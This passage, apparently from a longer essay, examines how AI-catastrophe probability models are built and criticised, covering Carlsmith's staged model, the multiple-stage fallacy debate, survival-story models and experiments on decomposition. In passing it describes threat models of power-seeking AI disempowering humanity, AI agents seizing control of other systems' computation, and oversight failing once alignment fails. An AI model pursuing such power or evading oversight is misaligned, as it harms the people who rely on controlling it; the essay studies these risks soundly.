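| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 15% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 65% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 65% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
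| **Total** | **5.1%** | **5.1%** |

These two people have similar totals, but they disagree about when capable AI will arrive, how hard it is to make safe, and how easily people could recover from a disaster. The same news would also change their totals by different amounts. If researchers showed that safe systems are much harder to build, and the other numbers stayed the same, Carlsmith's total would rise to about 13% and the second person's to about 34%. Both can see from the stages that the difficulty of building safe systems is worth investigating.

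When Katja Grace, who led the 2017 survey of AI researchers, presented her own model of AI risk in 2023, she hoped listeners would notice something wrong with a step and try to do better, or build an entirely different model. She didn't particularly want them to adopt her number.

These benefits go mostly to people who build a model or study its parts. A newspaper reader who sees "5%" gets none of them. Modelling can also waste effort, or worse. Hanson suspects that people make plans partly to impress each other or to justify themselves, and says that the law often excuses a firm for causing harm if the firm had a plan to prevent it, even an ineffective one. A company could likewise use a risk model as proof of diligence without changing what it does.

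Hanson thought it was too early to do much about AI risk, and that people should mostly wait for concrete problems and then fix them. His argument depends on being able to try again. Waiting is reasonable if small failures come first and resemble the large one, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that arrives without warning and can't be undone. A model can include the probability of useful warnings, as Carlsmith's did.

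### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose making scenario-building a regular institution. They worry about disasters that nobody has thought of, because an analyst can't assign a probability to an event that nobody has listed. They also want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

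A government terrorism-insurance programme asked American insurers to imagine that a car bomb had exploded on a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The instructions specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137, and the speed and direction of the wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The exercise dealt mainly with the severity of the attack and left aside its likelihood.

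Carpenter and colleagues propose asking both questions about AI. An agency would write a detailed story of a disaster and send it to underwriters, the people at insurance companies who assess risks and set prices. The underwriters would estimate the disaster's probability over some period and the damage it would cause, while also tracking real events. The agency would combine these estimates with those for earlier scenarios, publish the story and the revised figures, and then write another story.

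In the simplest case, the expected yearly loss from a scenario is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average damage. A disaster that happens once in 200 years on average and costs $100 billion has an expected loss of $500 million a year. If an analyst doesn't write scenarios and has only a 30% chance of thinking of this one, their estimate will on average leave out 70% of the loss, or $350 million a year. In the paper's notation, the error is (π − 1) × λ × ξ, where π is the chance of noticing the scenario, λ is its frequency and ξ is its average damage.

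Speculation improves the estimate only if the underwriters' figures are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that imagining disasters doesn't test those figures against reality, and they add a version of the model in which underwriters misjudge the damage. These mistakes average out to zero, so they make the estimate noisier without pushing it up or down. The experiments with detailed stories are a reason to doubt that real mistakes would average out. If an underwriter reads a vivid account of a disaster and gives it too high a probability, more rounds of speculation will add more exaggerated numbers. The exaggeration can be large when the true probabilities are small. If a hundred different scenarios each had a true chance of 1 in a million, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000, but underwriters who never went below 1 in 1,000 would estimate it at about 1 in 10.

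Carpenter and colleagues expect detail to have the opposite effect. They think a structured story can hold down people's estimates for implausible events, presumably because it shows everything that would have to go wrong. That could be true of underwriters, who have more practice with such judgements than students do. Researchers could test it by giving some underwriters a short version of a scenario and others a long version, then comparing their estimates.

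Keeping the writers and underwriters independent, as the proposal recommends, may help too. In the last study by Buehler and colleagues, people who predicted when someone else would finish made more use of that person's past experience and, instead of showing the usual optimism, guessed too late. An underwriter who didn't invent a disaster scenario may likewise be less attached to it, but won't necessarily estimate its probability accurately.

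The paper also acknowledges that people who speculate regularly might become overconfident and underestimate what they still haven't imagined. The mechanics made much the same mistake when they gave too little probability to causes missing from their diagram.

### Predicting what people will choose

Some numbers in a risk model depend on what people decide to do. Grace said of her own model, at the end of her talk, that if people put more effort into finding out what happens inside AI systems, that would change the chance that they can't get those systems to do what they want. Estimating such a number means forecasting both how hard the problem is and how much effort people will put into it.

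Forecasting another person's choices is usually unproblematic, but forecasting one's own is stranger. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares a player who predicts that she will lose a match with one who decides to throw it. Both expect to lose, but only the second has settled the question by making up her mind. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can sensibly assign a probability to an action while still deciding whether to do it.

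Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn thought that a person shouldn't assign probabilities to her own options while she is deciding between them. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi applies the betting picture of credence to a person's own choices. Suppose a woman choosing between tea and coffee prefers tea. Someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if she chooses tea. She should be willing to pay 90 pence for it, because she can then choose tea and make 10 pence. The same reasoning works at any price up to £1. If her credence is the price she considers fair, she must be certain that she will choose tea. But on Levi's view, she can't be certain of that and still treat coffee as something she might choose, so she has no decision left to make.

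Levi concluded that the price of the ticket reflects what she prefers and what she controls, not what she believes she will do. A big enough bet could even change her choice, since a ticket that paid £1,000 for choosing coffee would persuade most tea drinkers. Spohn objected that probabilities for her own options are no use to her, because to choose well she needs to know what would follow from each drink. Levi agreed, and said that a person could have such probabilities without contradicting herself, but that they would play no part in her decision.

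Rabinowicz examined these arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and was not persuaded. He pointed out that being willing to buy the ticket *and* choose tea is different from being willing to buy the ticket alone. If the woman has any doubt that she will choose tea, a ticket that costs almost £1 and pays £1 is a bad bet. Levi replied that in his example she controls both parts, so she can have no such doubt, and that if she doesn't control her choice, she isn't really deliberating. They disagreed partly about whether a person's fair price for a bet is the same in every situation where it is offered.

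Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the ban altogether. He argues that people can rationally have credences about their own options and that these credences have many possible theoretical uses. He adds that if the ban were right, everyone who deliberated would have gaps in their credences, which would cause problems for several basic parts of probability theory.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Katia Vavova takes a position between the two. She compares two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. The first is thinking of training for it and has kept about 30% of their past exercise resolutions. The second would certainly do the training but has to win a place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first person would be wrong to treat giving up as something that might happen to them, like losing a lottery, because that choice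 is theirs. They can still use the 30% as a sign that the training will be hard and that they may need help to keep going.

Most people who estimate AI risk are closer to the bookmaker, who forecasts events he doesn't control. Carlsmith didn't control which systems companies would release, so he could forecast their behaviour like anyone else's. But for the head of an AI company, an estimate that developers have a 65% chance of releasing dangerous systems that go on to cause enormous damage is partly a forecast of what her own employees will do. It would be odd for her to accept the 65% as a fact about the world before deciding what to release, because her decision affects it.

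She can avoid the problem by asking about each option separately. Imagine a government that is deciding whether to require safety tests for new AI systems. Its advisers think the risk of catastrophe is 4% with the tests and 12% without them. The government should compare those two numbers, and doesn't need a probability for its own decision. An outside observer who thinks there is a 30% chance that it will require the tests can combine them:

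0.30 × 4% + 0.70 × 12% = 9.6%

If the government then announces the tests, the observer's estimate falls to 4%, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. Levi and Hájek could both accept this calculation. Levi objects to assigning probabilities to one's own options, but not to assigning them to what would happen *given* each option.

Stating the assumed policy can also show that people are answering different questions. In a 2023 online discussion, an AI safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, allowing for the efforts people would realistically make to prevent one. He first guessed that the chance would be 50% with no policy effort, then corrected himself to say that this figure covered only takeovers by systems humans had built, for which his estimate with realistic efforts was 15%. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover was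 perhaps 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

Another participant's figure of at least 95% rested on a different assumption from the researcher's 50%. That participant assumed that whatever safety measures people tried would be inadequate, which comes close to assuming that the takeover happens. The researcher assumed that nobody tried, and thought that the problem might be easy enough for companies to solve while making a good product. They probably did disagree about how hard the problem is, but by less than the two figures suggest. The researcher also doubted that "no effort" described a fully coherent possibility, because it is difficult to say where ordinary product development stops and an effort to prevent a takeover begins. To be useful, an assumption about effort therefore needs to be specific about who does what, and for how long.

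A probability model that includes government decisions also has to specify the reasons for them. Suppose a forecaster thinks that governments will regulate AI strictly only after a frightening accident. Her probability of catastrophe might then be higher with strict regulation than without it, because the regulation would be a sign that AI had turned out to be dangerous. This would not mean that regulation causes catastrophes. A government that wants to know what its rules would achieve should ask her how likely catastrophe would be if it introduced them now, without a new accident prompting the decision.

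People can also doubt that they will stick to a policy they are about to choose. A company might promise to stop training its models if they become dangerous, but suspect that it would break the promise under pressure from competitors. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that people may use such predictions when they deliberate, but that the standards for an ideally rational and strong-willed person still apply to some extent to people who fall short of them. On that view, the company should take its likely weakness into account, perhaps by letting an outsider enforce the promise, but shouldn't treat it as a full excuse.

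### Why planners and modellers can make opposite errors

Planners tend to be too confident that they will complete every step. Catastrophe modellers who made the same mistake would overestimate the chance that every step towards the catastrophe would happen, so their overall estimates would be too high. Yet critics often say that models with many stages give estimates that are too low.

One likely reason is that planners rarely multiply probabilities. A student with ten tasks, each with a 95% chance of going smoothly, has only about a 60% chance of finishing them all without trouble if the tasks are independent. She can easily miss this because no single task looks worrying. A modeller who writes down the ten probabilities and multiplies them will see it, but can make other mistakes, such as forgetting to raise the probabilities of later steps given that the earlier ones have happened.

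Planners and modellers also hope for different outcomes. Students want to finish their theses, and Buehler and colleagues suggest that people are especially inclined to explain away past failures when they dislike what those failures imply. Hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, so if wishful thinking affects a modeller at all, it will probably make each step towards disaster look less likely.

The planning fallacy can still affect a risk model in another way, because preventing a catastrophe is itself a project. An AI company that expects to finish its safety work before it releases a powerful system is predicting a completion time. Professionals get these predictions wrong as well as students. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul power station equipment. If safety work also tends to finish late, a modeller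 who believes the company's schedule will underestimate the risk.

The research on planning is therefore most useful for the stages that depend on someone finishing work on time, where the modeller can ask how late similar work has usually been. It doesn't justify raising or lowering every estimate of catastrophic risk.

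## Why multiplying many stages can give too low or too high an answer

Many people who follow the debate about AI risk distrust models that multiply the probabilities of successive stages, because they suspect that a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. The multiplication is sound, but people can use the wrong numbers or leave out stages.

### The chain rule

These models rest on the chain rule of probability, which extends the earlier concert example to any number of events. For four events:

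P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

The multiplication rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so no discovery about AI could refute it. The events don't have to be independent, because each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier events.

Someone who ignores the conditions can be wrong by an enormous amount. For example, a jar holds jelly beans that are all the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that 100 beans drawn from the jar are all blue is 1/3. The first bean has a 1/3 chance of being blue, and if it is, all the others must be blue too, so the other 99 numbers in the chain are all 1. Someone who overlooked this might give each bean a 1/3 chance and multiply 1/3 by itself 100 times, which comes to about 2 in 10⁴⁸.

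Stages in a risk model are rarely linked so closely, but they often share a cause. Suppose a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful company skips any given safety check 10% of the time, and a careless one 90% of the time. Before anyone knows which kind it is, the chance that it skips a particular check is 50%. Multiplying four of these 50% chances gives a 6% chance that it skips all four checks. But a company that has skipped one check is probably careless, so its chance of skipping the second is 82%. If it keeps skipping checks, the chance rises to 89% for the third and 90% for the fourth. Multiplying 50% by these three figures gives the correct answer, 33%.

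### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2016 Yudkowsky used the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a falsely low probability by multiplying the probabilities of a list of stages. His main example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and thought he had at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

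Trump's winning the nomination doesn't by itself make 2% a bad forecast, and Yudkowsky allowed that it might have been reasonable at the time. He objected to the numbers for the later stages. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets put his chance at 75%. Silver's figures implied at most 25% for a candidate in that position. Someone who has already passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the remaining two should be higher. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had estimated those chances by imagining Trump as he seemed in August 2015. He added that even people who know they should adjust for the earlier stages tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing it happen.

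The comparison is a little unfair to Silver. Besides knowing that Trump had passed four stages, bettors in March could see how many delegates he had and who was left in the race. Some of the gap between 25% and 75% may therefore reflect news that Silver couldn't have had.

Yudkowsky also thought that people avoid very high probabilities and prefer numbers nearer the middle. With ten stages, small differences in these numbers have a large effect:

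| Probability given to each of ten stages | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who says 90% at each of ten stages when 95% would be right is off by only five percentage points each time, which hardly anyone would notice, but their final answer is 35% instead of 60%. Learning about overconfidence can make this worse, because a person who has read that people's "90%" predictions often fail may be afraid to say 95%. Somebody who wants a low answer can also keep adding stages. Caution is a mistake only when the evidence supports the higher number, so a forecaster whose "95%" predictions come true 80% of the time is right to be cautious.

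Yudkowsky's remaining complaint was that modellers forget other routes to the same outcome. A chain gives the probability that *every* listed stage happens. If the outcome can happen without one of them, its probability is higher. Trump, for example, won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth. Suppose a chain gives 5%, and the outcome still has a 10% chance of happening if any stage fails. The total is then 5% + 0.95 × 10%, or 14.5%, nearly three times the chain's figure.

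Yudkowsky concluded that people shouldn't use the method at all, but a modeller can address his objections by raising the later numbers, using 95% or 99% where the evidence supports it, and adding an allowance for other routes. The usual alternative is to judge the overall probability directly, which can also produce errors. The forecasters who gave a higher probability to an invasion of Poland plus a diplomatic break than others gave to the break alone were judging each description as a whole. Multiplying stages prevents this mistake because no stage can have a probability above 100%, so adding one can't raise the result.

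### Kaufman's defence of his estimate

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Kaufman estimated the chance of success by listing what could go wrong at each step. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016) answered him point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*.

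Kaufman's probabilities were conditional, as he explained in a footnote. His number for the cryonics company going out of business, for example, was the chance that it would fail given that society hadn't collapsed. He also didn't expect the cost of simulating a brain to be much of an obstacle, because a society that had succeeded at the earlier steps would probably have cheap, powerful computers.

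He thought the only main route to revival was to scan the frozen brain and simulate it on a computer. He gave reviving the body itself a chance of less than 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He denied having tried to get a low answer. He had wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the model's estimate had reached a threshold he chose beforehand.

Kaufman admitted that his first version had included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing. He had corrected this before Yudkowsky criticised him. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine having really seen several surprising things happen, and thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

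Kaufman defended the method in general by pointing out that businesses use it all the time. An online shop might estimate how many visitors will look at a product, how many of those will add it to their basket, and how many of those will pay. Kaufman said that such estimates do much better than directly guessing the share of visitors who buy something, though he gave no figures. But a shop can count how many people reach each stage, and nobody can do that for cryonics or AI catastrophe. His example shows that multiplying works when the numbers for the stages are good, which Yudkowsky hadn't denied.

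Other people complained about the name. One commenter joked online about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. He thought Yudkowsky had found real errors but that many readers had remembered the label and skipped the explanation. A critic who calls a six-stage model an example of the fallacy still has to find a stage whose probability is too low or a route the modeller missed.

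Another commenter tried to show that models with six or more stages underestimate the true probability at least 90% of the time. He gave a good forecaster a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the later ones. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance of underestimating none of the six. This argument is itself a product of six guesses, and it overlooks that an overestimate at one stage can offset an underestimate at another.

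### How a list of alternatives can inflate a total

Adding up the probabilities of a list of alternatives can push an estimate up in much the same way, as in the earlier example of underwriters who never went below 1 in 1,000. Each error can look harmless, but if a modeller gives 5% to each of ten disasters that can't happen together, when the right figure is 1%, the total is 50% instead of 10%.

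People seldom write out a long sum like this. More often, they say that the case for an outcome is "disjunctive", meaning that many routes lead to it, and leave the listener to imagine a high total. Adding probabilities also gives too high a total when the alternatives overlap. Someone who gives 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China can't add them and conclude that war is certain, because both wars might happen.

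If any one requirement for an outcome fails, the outcome doesn't happen. A safe landing that requires ten parts of a plane to work can therefore go wrong in ten ways. For the same reason, the risk of catastrophe tends to look low when an estimate lists many requirements for catastrophe, and high when it lists many requirements for safety.

Pessimists about AI sometimes reason in this second way. In a fictional dialogue posted online, one character argues that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI systems become too powerful for people to correct, and that people won't solve every resulting problem at the first attempt. If each of 24 problems had an independent 95% chance of being solved, the chance of solving them all would be only 29%. The other character asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again. By the same reasoning, nobody could build a program that draws pictures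 from written descriptions, because it has to get the composition, the colours and much else right. Such programs exist, partly because one training method improves all these things together. A reader replied that the developers of these programs had many attempts, since a bad picture does little harm. The chance of solving all the problems is therefore higher if they share a solution or allow several attempts.

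### Carlsmith's caveats and his reviewers

In his report on AI risk, Carlsmith warned that people may fail to imagine the earlier stages being true, and may be reluctant to give any stage a very high probability. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all six of his stages, so his total was a lower bound. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. But he thought short arguments had a problem too, because a single broad claim can hide how many things would have to happen for it to be true.

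The shorter version in his appendix has three stages, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of stages made no difference, because he had tried to keep his answers consistent. He said that he was used to thinking in terms of the six stages and that the exercise probably did little to remove any bias.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed Carlsmith's report and thought its 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about every stage tend to give each one a probability near 50%. Multiplying n stages then gives an answer near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried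 that it came mostly from the method.

Soares then tried both versions. With three stages he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With six he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He had guessed beforehand that the longer version would give the lower answer, and it did, even though he was trying to avoid the fallacy. These are one person's quick guesses, but going from three stages to six lowered his answer by only eight percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Most of that gap comes from different views about AI. Carlsmith's own explanation was that he gave a substantial chance of "no" to many claims that Soares thought were more than 90% likely.

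Soares also suggested building a chain for survival and comparing it with the chain for catastrophe. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and are competent to solve it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these requirements probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares said that these weren't his own numbers. They are about as moderate as Carlsmith's, but lead to a risk fifteen times as high.

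Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three requirements, which is Yudkowsky's complaint about missing routes applied to survival. For instance, they might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. If people had even a 30% chance of surviving in futures where at least one requirement was missing, the total probability of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 46%.

Carlsmith also argued that some claims do need many separate things to happen. His example was a prediction that a person will win the lottery and then, on the next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. It makes sense to break this prediction into stages and multiply their probabilities. When stages share a cause, he thought a good model should estimate the probability of that cause separately. For Trump, the modeller could estimate how likely he was to be a really effective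 campaigner. Suppose that probability was 10%, and Trump had an 80% chance of the nomination if he was one and a 1% chance if he wasn't. His total chance would be 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 1%, or about 9%. After four successes, the modeller would be much more confident that Trump was an effective campaigner and would raise his chances at the last two stages.

A shared cause of this kind is harder to find for AI catastrophe. Carlsmith suggested very fast progress in AI, a generally incompetent response from society, or Yudkowsky being right about many things at once. But he thought some stages had little to do with each other. For example, the difficulty of making AI safe doesn't seem to depend much on how soon powerful AI arrives. He conceded that trillion-dollar damage and the disempowerment of humanity might be more closely linked than he had assumed, and said he had been thinking about revising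 that number.

Another reviewer, a forecaster, gave Carlsmith's six stages probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%, so a six-stage model doesn't have to produce a low answer. But he too thought that the way Carlsmith had divided up the question encouraged one. He compared the future of AI to a strategy board game in which players aim for a position they can expect to win from. For AI, that would be a situation in which no developer is likely to release a system that takes control. Readers of Carlsmith's model may imagine only one developer or one set of systems, and forget how many developers have to avoid a disaster. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding one, the chance that all of them would do so is only 36%.

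Carlsmith agreed that this kind of stable situation was important and that his report could have said more about it. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future overall would be too broad a task, because it would also have to cover deliberate misuse of AI, disasters with other causes, and merely mediocre futures.

### A model that starts from destruction

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), approached the problem from the other end. They examined a two-step argument for catastrophe, which is that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if at least one of these claims is false. They described four ways this could happen, which they called survival stories:

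- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it so powerful.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems have dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect them and switch them off.

The paper treats these as layers of protection, as in the "Swiss cheese" models that safety researchers use for accidents. Each slice is a safeguard with holes in it, and an accident happens only when something passes through a hole in every slice. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on through all four.

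Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, points out that people debating existential risk usually assume that humanity will survive and ask how it might not. Cappelen and his co-authors start from destruction and ask what might prevent it. This may change which possibilities people think of, but the calculation is still a product of conditional probabilities, as in Carlsmith's model. Someone unsure about every layer who gives each of the four a 50% chance of failing gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. At 80% per layer the result is 41%, and at 90% it is 66%. Soares's objection to giving moderate numbers at every stage therefore applies here too.

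Readers also can't directly compare the result with Carlsmith's. Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment* that the survival model covers the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith's model ends in 2070. A safeguard has many more chances to fail over the longer period.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) accepts the formula but questions the 50% chance of failure given to the last layer, oversight. People will probably use AI to supervise AI, and if alignment has already failed, they can't trust the systems they would need, so oversight is less likely to work. Grossi supposed that half the chance of successful oversight comes from methods that rely on aligned AI. Without those methods, the chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, so the chance of failure rises to 75%. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%, up from 6.25%. He also considered methods that rely on a research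 ban. If three kinds of oversight contribute equally to the chance of success, and only one still works after the earlier failures, the risk rises to 10.4%.

The direction of this correction is more convincing than its size. The 9.4% and 10.4% depend on Grossi dividing oversight into two or three kinds and treating them as equally likely, and nothing in the evidence supports dividing it that way. He acknowledged that the principle behind this step is controversial. His underlying point, like the one about the careless company, is that one failure can make the next more likely.

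Grossi also doubted that the layers fail one after another in a fixed order. An attempt to use one safeguard can weaken another. Suppose a frightening accident leads governments to restrict AI research, and its funding dries up. If powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly because AI systems have improved themselves, people may understand it less well than they would have without the restrictions. The attempted ban would then have made oversight more likely to fail. The chain rule can account for this if the modeller estimates how likely oversight is to fail after a ban has failed. But if the model includes only whether each layer works, it is easy to overlook how trying to use one layer affects the others.

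Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* argues that the approach may also overestimate the risk because the list of survival stories may be incomplete. Humanity might survive while many AI systems continue to grow more powerful, which none of the four stories quite describes. The obvious remedy is to add a layer for "other survival stories", but Grossi thought there was no sensible way to give it a number. If the layer had a 50% chance of failing, the risk would fall from the original 6.25% to about 3.1%. If it turned out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk would fall to about 0.4%, even though finding out how many stories there were gave the person making the estimate no information about how likely each one was.

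### Experiments on breaking questions into parts

Psychologists have tested whether people estimate quantities better by breaking them into parts and multiplying. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, gave ten questions to 280 people recruited through a university newspaper. Some people estimated each answer directly, while others estimated its parts, which were then multiplied. The researchers scored each answer by how many times too high or too low it was, so a perfect answer scored 1. The table shows the average scores for seven of the questions. All but the wheat question are about the United States.

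| Quantity | Estimated directly | Estimated from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the country | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Breaking the question up helped most when the answer was a very large number that people knew little about. It improved the answers to five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, though two of those improvements were small enough to be chance. It made the answers worse on three of the four questions with small answers. Most of these losses in accuracy were also uncertain, but the loss on the question about Argentine immigrants was large and clear.

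MacGregor and Armstrong said the method should work only when the whole quantity is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't all tend in the same direction. Two parts that are each 20% too high give an answer that is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The question about immigrants did not meet these conditions. People disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, and their estimates of one part, the population of the United States, were typically wrong by a factor of about two.

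Risk models often fail the same tests. If people avoid high probabilities, they will tend to err in the same direction at different stages. A modeller who sets each of six stages a tenth too low will get a total that is 47% too low. The stages may also be no easier to judge than the whole. Carlsmith's fifth stage asks what would happen after misaligned AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, which is at least as hard to imagine as an AI catastrophe in general.

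None of the ten questions asked for a probability, so the results may not apply to probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong thought that very small numbers would cause much the same trouble as very large ones, and gave the risk of dying from botulism as an example. If they are right, breaking a question into parts may be more useful for a one-in-a-million risk than for one that people already put somewhere between 5% and 50%. Breaking a question up is unlikely to cure overconfidence. People who estimated from parts expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the true value, but only 9% were. For direct estimates, the figures were 39% and 11%.

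Later research has much the same gaps. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Michael Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly few studies that compared decomposition with direct forecasts. Most of the successes they reported were in tasks such as extending a series of past sales figures, where forecasters estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. They also cited a warning that breaking up a judgement can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when answering so many questions tires people out. *Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making*, which examined decisions about how much stock a shop should order, found that random errors in people's judgements made splitting the task less effective, but that splitting became the better approach when people also received suggested quantities.

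*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes a direct test for yes-or-no events. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, sometimes multiplying stages and sometimes using another method, and could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. With only about 35 forecasts of each kind, the test could detect a large difference between the methods but not a modest one. A bigger version could use events with several real stages and a known result, such as whether a bill will pass its committee, win a vote and become law. Researchers could then check the probability given to each stage as well as the overall one, and see whether people do set the later ones too low.

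## Why people change an estimate after they have built the model

In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 5.1% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance to the relevant systems becoming feasible by then. Because his catastrophe can't happen without the systems, these numbers imply another one:

chance of catastrophe if the systems become feasible = 5.1% / 65% = 7.9%

Carlsmith was in effect predicting that once such machines existed, he would give humanity about a 92% chance of being all right. Fairly soon after publishing the report, he realised that he didn't expect to be that confident. He imagined facing a machine better than any person at science, strategy and persuasion, and then billions of them. He expected to be very frightened, and a risk of 8% seemed much too low.

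This kind of check can show that someone's beliefs conflict, but not which belief is wrong. If Carlsmith thought a catastrophe would be 15% likely once the systems were feasible, he could keep his 65% chance of their becoming feasible and raise his total to about 10%. He could also keep the total near 5% and cut that chance to about 33%, or decide that 15% was an overreaction. In March 2022 he said that he had increased his numbers, especially for stages 2 to 5, and that the total was now above 10%, although he hadn't settled on exact figures.

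None of the stages had to change much. The table shows the effect of raising each of stages 2 to 5 by ten percentage points. The new figures are illustrative and aren't Carlsmith's.

| Stage | Carlsmith in 2021 | With ten points added to stages 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 50% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 75% |
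| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 50% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **Total** | **5.1%** | **10.4%** |

The total doubles, though hardly anyone would object to any one of the four changes. This makes it easy to correct numbers that were a little too low at every stage, but just as easy to reach 10% because the modeller wants that total. Readers can't tell which happened unless the modeller gives a reason for each change.

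### How Grace got from 14% to 19%

Katja Grace adjusted her estimate during the talk where she presented it. In her 2023 model, thinking is a resource that people use to get what they want. Humanity does about 8 billion years of thinking each year, and AI could add far more. Grace asked how much of the new thinking would serve AI agents whose goals conflict with a good future for people.

She guessed that 28% of AI systems would be agents with goals of their own. These agents might spend half their thinking on those goals and the other half on useful work for people, who might otherwise stop using them. She also guessed that the agents would gain control of 20% of the thinking done by AI systems that are merely tools. The agents would then control this share of all AI thinking:

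0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2 = 28.4%

She guessed that half of the agents' goals would be bad, which leaves 14% of AI thinking working towards bad futures.

This 14% is the average share of thinking that goes to bad goals, not the probability of catastrophe. Bad goals might get 14% of the thinking in every possible future, or they might get 50% in a quarter of futures and 2% in the rest. The average is the same in both cases. But if good goals always get 20%, bad goals never get a larger share than good goals in the first case, while in the second they do in a quarter of futures.

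Grace therefore made another version of the model in which the quantities could vary. More thinking went towards bad goals than good ones in 27% of its possible futures. She told the audience that she had made up her inputs, including the share of thinking that goes towards good futures.

She then lowered the 27% to about 18% because of two things the model left out. First, AI agents with bad goals may want different things and get in each other's way. Second, thinking isn't the only resource that matters, so clever AI systems won't necessarily become powerful if people own them and keep the money the systems earn. At the end of the talk she gave an overall probability of 19%, which she had reached that morning away from the stage, and said she might change it the next day.

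The reduction from 27% to 18% is large, and Grace could have included it in the model as another stage. If a catastrophe happens only when bad goals get more thinking than good ones, she was giving it a two-thirds chance in those futures. If it also has a 5% chance in all the other futures, the figure for the bad ones has to be about 53%:

0.27 × 53% + 0.73 × 5% = 18%

Writing out the reasons for changing an estimate lets other people dispute them. For example, Carlsmith's report mentions that AI systems with different goals might cooperate against humans, which would weaken Grace's first reason for a lower estimate.

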